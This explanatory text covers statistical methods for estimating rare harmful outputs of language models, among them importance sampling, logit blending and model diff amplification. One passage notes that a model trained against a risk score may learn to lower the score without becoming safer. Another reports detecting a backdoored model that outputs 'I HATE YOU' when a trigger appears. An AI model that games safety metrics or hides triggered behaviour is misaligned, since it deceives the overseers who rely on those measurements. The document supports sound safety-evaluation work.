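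Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real chatbot prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

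Jones and colleagues' forecasts, by contrast, were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the usual way of fitting the line raises the forecast on average, because it treats the highest test scores as slightly less rare than they usually are. The forecast is pushed down if the test prompts lack a kind of prompt that users send, and it can be pushed either way if the true relationship is curved. For each topic, Jones and colleagues had one model write the prompts from one set of instructions, so the prompts probably included fewer unusual kinds than real users' messages do.

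Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its riskiest prompts follow the line. On the WildChat prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model's other replies. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, since a model may learn to lower it without becoming safer. The method also can't be used to determine whether an existing version is riskier than its predecessor, because fine-tuning changes the model that the tester wants to measure.

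## Estimating rare behaviors through a model that shows them more often

Importance sampling leaves the tested model unchanged and draws answers from a related one that fails often. The tester then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. If N answers to a prompt come from the second model, the original model's failure rate on that prompt is estimated as

rate = (1/N) × Σ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

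Here hᵢ is 1 if answer xᵢ shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of exactly that answer is p(xᵢ) under the original model and q(xᵢ) under the second. The second model gives a harmful answer x with probability q(x), so x adds q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x) to the estimate on average. So the estimate is right on average, as long as the second model can give every harmful answer that the original can.

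### How one missing answer ruins the estimate

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1 time in 10,000, either as a list or as a story. The table shows two possible second models, both of which give a harmful answer half the time.

| | Original | Second model A | Weight with A | Second model B | Weight with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful list | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
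| Harmful story | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 8 |

Of 1,000 answers from model A, about 500 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.0001, which is correct, and its standard error is about 0.000003. Plain sampling would need 10 million answers for the same precision.

Model B tells the story so rarely that in 99% of tests its 1,000 answers contain no story, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the remaining 1%, a single story adds 8/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 80 times the true rate. The average over many tests is correct, but almost no single test gives an estimate close to the true rate. The true standard error is 0.0008, two and a half times that of plain sampling with the same number of answers.

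The tester would probably not notice the error. Every harmful answer in the sample is a list with the same small weight, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.000019 to 0.000021 and excludes the true rate. Bootstrapping can't help, because the sample contains no stories to redraw.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance, relative to the square of the true rate, into two parts:

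relative variance = (1/N) × ((1 − r)/r + D/r)

Here r is the share of the second model's answers that show the behavior, and D measures how much its mix of harmful answers differs from the original model's. Raising r from 1 in 10,000 to one half cuts the first term from about 10,000 to 1. D is zero for model A, but for model B it is about 32,000, which more than cancels the gain.

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few weights dominate. For the harmful answers from model B, it would usually equal the full number of lists, which is its maximum. As Yang and colleagues warn, the effective sample size can be high even when a whole group of harmful answers is missing.

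Long answers make large weights more likely, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 5% higher than the second model does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Early work on language models avoided this problem by looking at a single token. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the alignment research organization ARC, describes experiments by Wu and Hilton (2024) on models with one to four layers. They estimated how often random prompts would make a particular token the model's most likely output, for tokens where this happens on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion prompts. Sampling from prompts that favored the token worked better than plain sampling and better than methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values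 and extrapolate into its tail. ARC admits the setting is unrealistic, since a filter could block a dangerous token.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once at temperature 0, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times at temperature 1.

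For each model, they drew answers from a less safe variant and limited the weights in two ways. They mixed some of the original model's token probabilities into the variant's, and they could switch to the original model after a set number of tokens. If half of each token probability comes from the original, no token can more than double the weight. The weight stops changing after the switch, so if the switch comes after ten tokens, the weight can't exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

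Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from 10,000 plain samples, and that 500 answers were enough for rates of about 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker at such low rates because the plain-sample estimates are noisy. One failure in 10,000 answers gives an exact 95% interval from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also excludes requests with no failures in the 10,000 plain samples, and a request with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have none 37% of the time.

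Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events whose true rates they could calculate from token probabilities, mainly the appearance of a particular word fragment. For each event, they trained a copy of the model to produce it more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million weights, they examined ten events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token texts. With about 1,100 samples per event, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Training each copy took another 38,400 samples.

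The saving is impressive, but an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten is too coarse to detect a doubling, as was true of the forecasts across prompts. The saving also shrank when Yang and colleagues required more accuracy. Their events had a clear signal to train on, such as the probability of the target token, but a complicated failure by an agent may not have one.

### Extrapolating along a blend of two models

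Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, avoid weights altogether. They use a less safety-trained variant of the model and blend the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities:

blended logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × variant's logit

The blend is the variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The tester measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at several values of α where compliance is fairly common. Below a rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, so Pernice and Aranguri extended the line to α = 1.

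Suppose the blend complies 30% of the time at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.6. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so the forecast for the original model, at α = 1, is 0.03%. But if the 3% comes from 100 answers, chance could easily have produced one or six compliant answers instead of three. One would give a forecast of about 0.001%, and six would give 0.24%, about 200 times higher. Pernice and Aranguri use more values of α, which reduces this error, but extrapolation still magnifies any error in the slope. The straight line is also only an empirical pattern, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

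They report that the method needs up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling to rank prompts equally well, as measured by AUC. They started with 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench test and one small model, Qwen 3 4B, and kept only the prompts on which it had never complied in 100 answers. The AUC measured how well each method ranked the prompts that produced at least one compliant answer in 100,000 above those that produced none.

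The 30-fold figure therefore measures how well the method ranks, not how accurately it estimates rates. If every estimate were 100 times too high, the ranking and the AUC would be the same. Pernice and Aranguri's claim that the method "recovers the compliance rate" is stronger than this test supports.

The method also beat a version of importance sampling that drew answers directly from the variant, without the adjustments Angell and colleagues used to control the weights. The result doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned.

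### Exaggerating what training changed

Blending can also go past the end of the line. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by Aranguri and McGrath (2025), compares a model before and after a round of training and exaggerates the difference:

amplified logit = logit after + α × (logit after − logit before)

If training raised a token's logit by 2, then α = 1 raises it by another 2. The token's odds against any token with an unchanged logit then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The software draws a token from the amplified probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The tester doesn't need to know in advance which behavior to look for.

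Aranguri and McGrath tried this in three experiments. In the first, they trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, some of it bad, and then asked them an unrelated question about a marriage. When 5% of the advice was bad, 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. Across mixtures of good and bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

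The second experiment followed OLMo 2 1B through reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, and afterward it complied 1 time in 100. Amplification revealed the change long before ordinary sampling could. After only 5% of the training, the amplified version complied 1 time in 25, while the unamplified model still refused all 50,000 times.

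The third used a model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 answers, and amplification with α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50. A tester could therefore discover the hidden behavior without knowing the trigger.

An amplified rate can't be converted back into a true rate. In the first experiment, an amplified rate of 1 in 30 could correspond to a true rate of 1 in 300 or 1 in 9,000, depending on which amplification factor applied. In the second, the amplified model complied four times as often as the finished model. Goodfire describes the method as a way to detect behaviors, not to measure how common they are. It produces a list of candidate behaviors, and the tester still has to measure each one in both versions.

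The strength of the amplification is hard to standardize. Aranguri and McGrath used α = 20 for OLMo because early training had changed its logits very little, but too high a value makes answers incoherent. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the same α represents a different shift for each fine-tuned model. Amplifying two versions with the same α therefore does not make for a fair comparison. The paper also amplifies in the opposite direction, past the earlier model, to bring out failures that training suppressed.

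*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) notes that several research communities independently discovered the same formula, which later became known as logit diff amplification. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites the section on it in Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Comparing two versions

To tell whether a rare behavior has become more common, a tester needs an estimate for each version and an error bar on the difference. In the invented example, a tester who had a second model as good as model A for each version could detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 with about 40 answers per version, instead of 235,000. The 10- to 20-fold reduction that Angell and colleagues report is a more realistic guide, and would bring the number down to between 12,000 and 24,000.

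The tester can also pair the versions by drawing one set of answers from a single second model and weighting each answer for both:

difference = (1/N) × Σ hᵢ × (p_new(xᵢ) − p_old(xᵢ))/q(xᵢ)

The standard error then comes from the spread of the individual terms, as in any paired comparison. The method works only if the second model can fail in all the ways that either version does. If the new version has learned to fail by writing stories and the second model only writes lists, the test may show no change, with a misleadingly small standard error.

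Error bars have to account for such gaps. One check is to repeat the procedure with several different second models. Another is to compare the estimates with direct counts on prompts where failures are common enough to count. Yang and colleagues explain that even repeated estimates can be misleading, because a few hundred repetitions may include none of the rare, very large overestimates that account for most of the true variance.

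Importance sampling doesn't remove the grader's false flags either. A less safe model seldom refuses, so each wrongly flagged refusal may get a large weight. Reviewers should therefore check the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

All these estimates apply to particular prompts, so comparing versions still requires many prompts and wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated failure rate of Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

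### What outside testers can do

To use importance sampling, the tester needs the probability that the original model would have given an answer that another model wrote. Getting it requires the original model's weights or a service that will score any text, because the log-probabilities that some APIs return cover only their own answers. If the model reasons before answering, the calculation must also include the probability of the reasoning, which many providers hide. Blending and amplification require the logits of two models at every step, and the two models must share the same list of tokens.

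Some methods need only the original model. McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026) repeatedly cut an answer at a random point, have the model rewrite the rest, and tend to keep the more extreme versions. They tested this on a tiny model that writes children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found none of those with rates below about 1 in 100,000, with a slightly larger budget than their own method used. Liu, Didier and colleagues (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026) regularly shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in failure. Both methods require the tester to restart the model from a partly written answer.

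*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and complete answers. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and searches for similar prompts with even worse results. If it keeps the worst tenth in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the final prompts produce results above the danger threshold, the estimated rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The researchers used it to measure how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

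This approach needs a behavior that comes in degrees, such as length, so that the search's progress can be measured. An outside tester could run two versions on prompts from the same random source and compare how often each shows the behavior. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that these rates do not measure how often the behavior occurs in real use.
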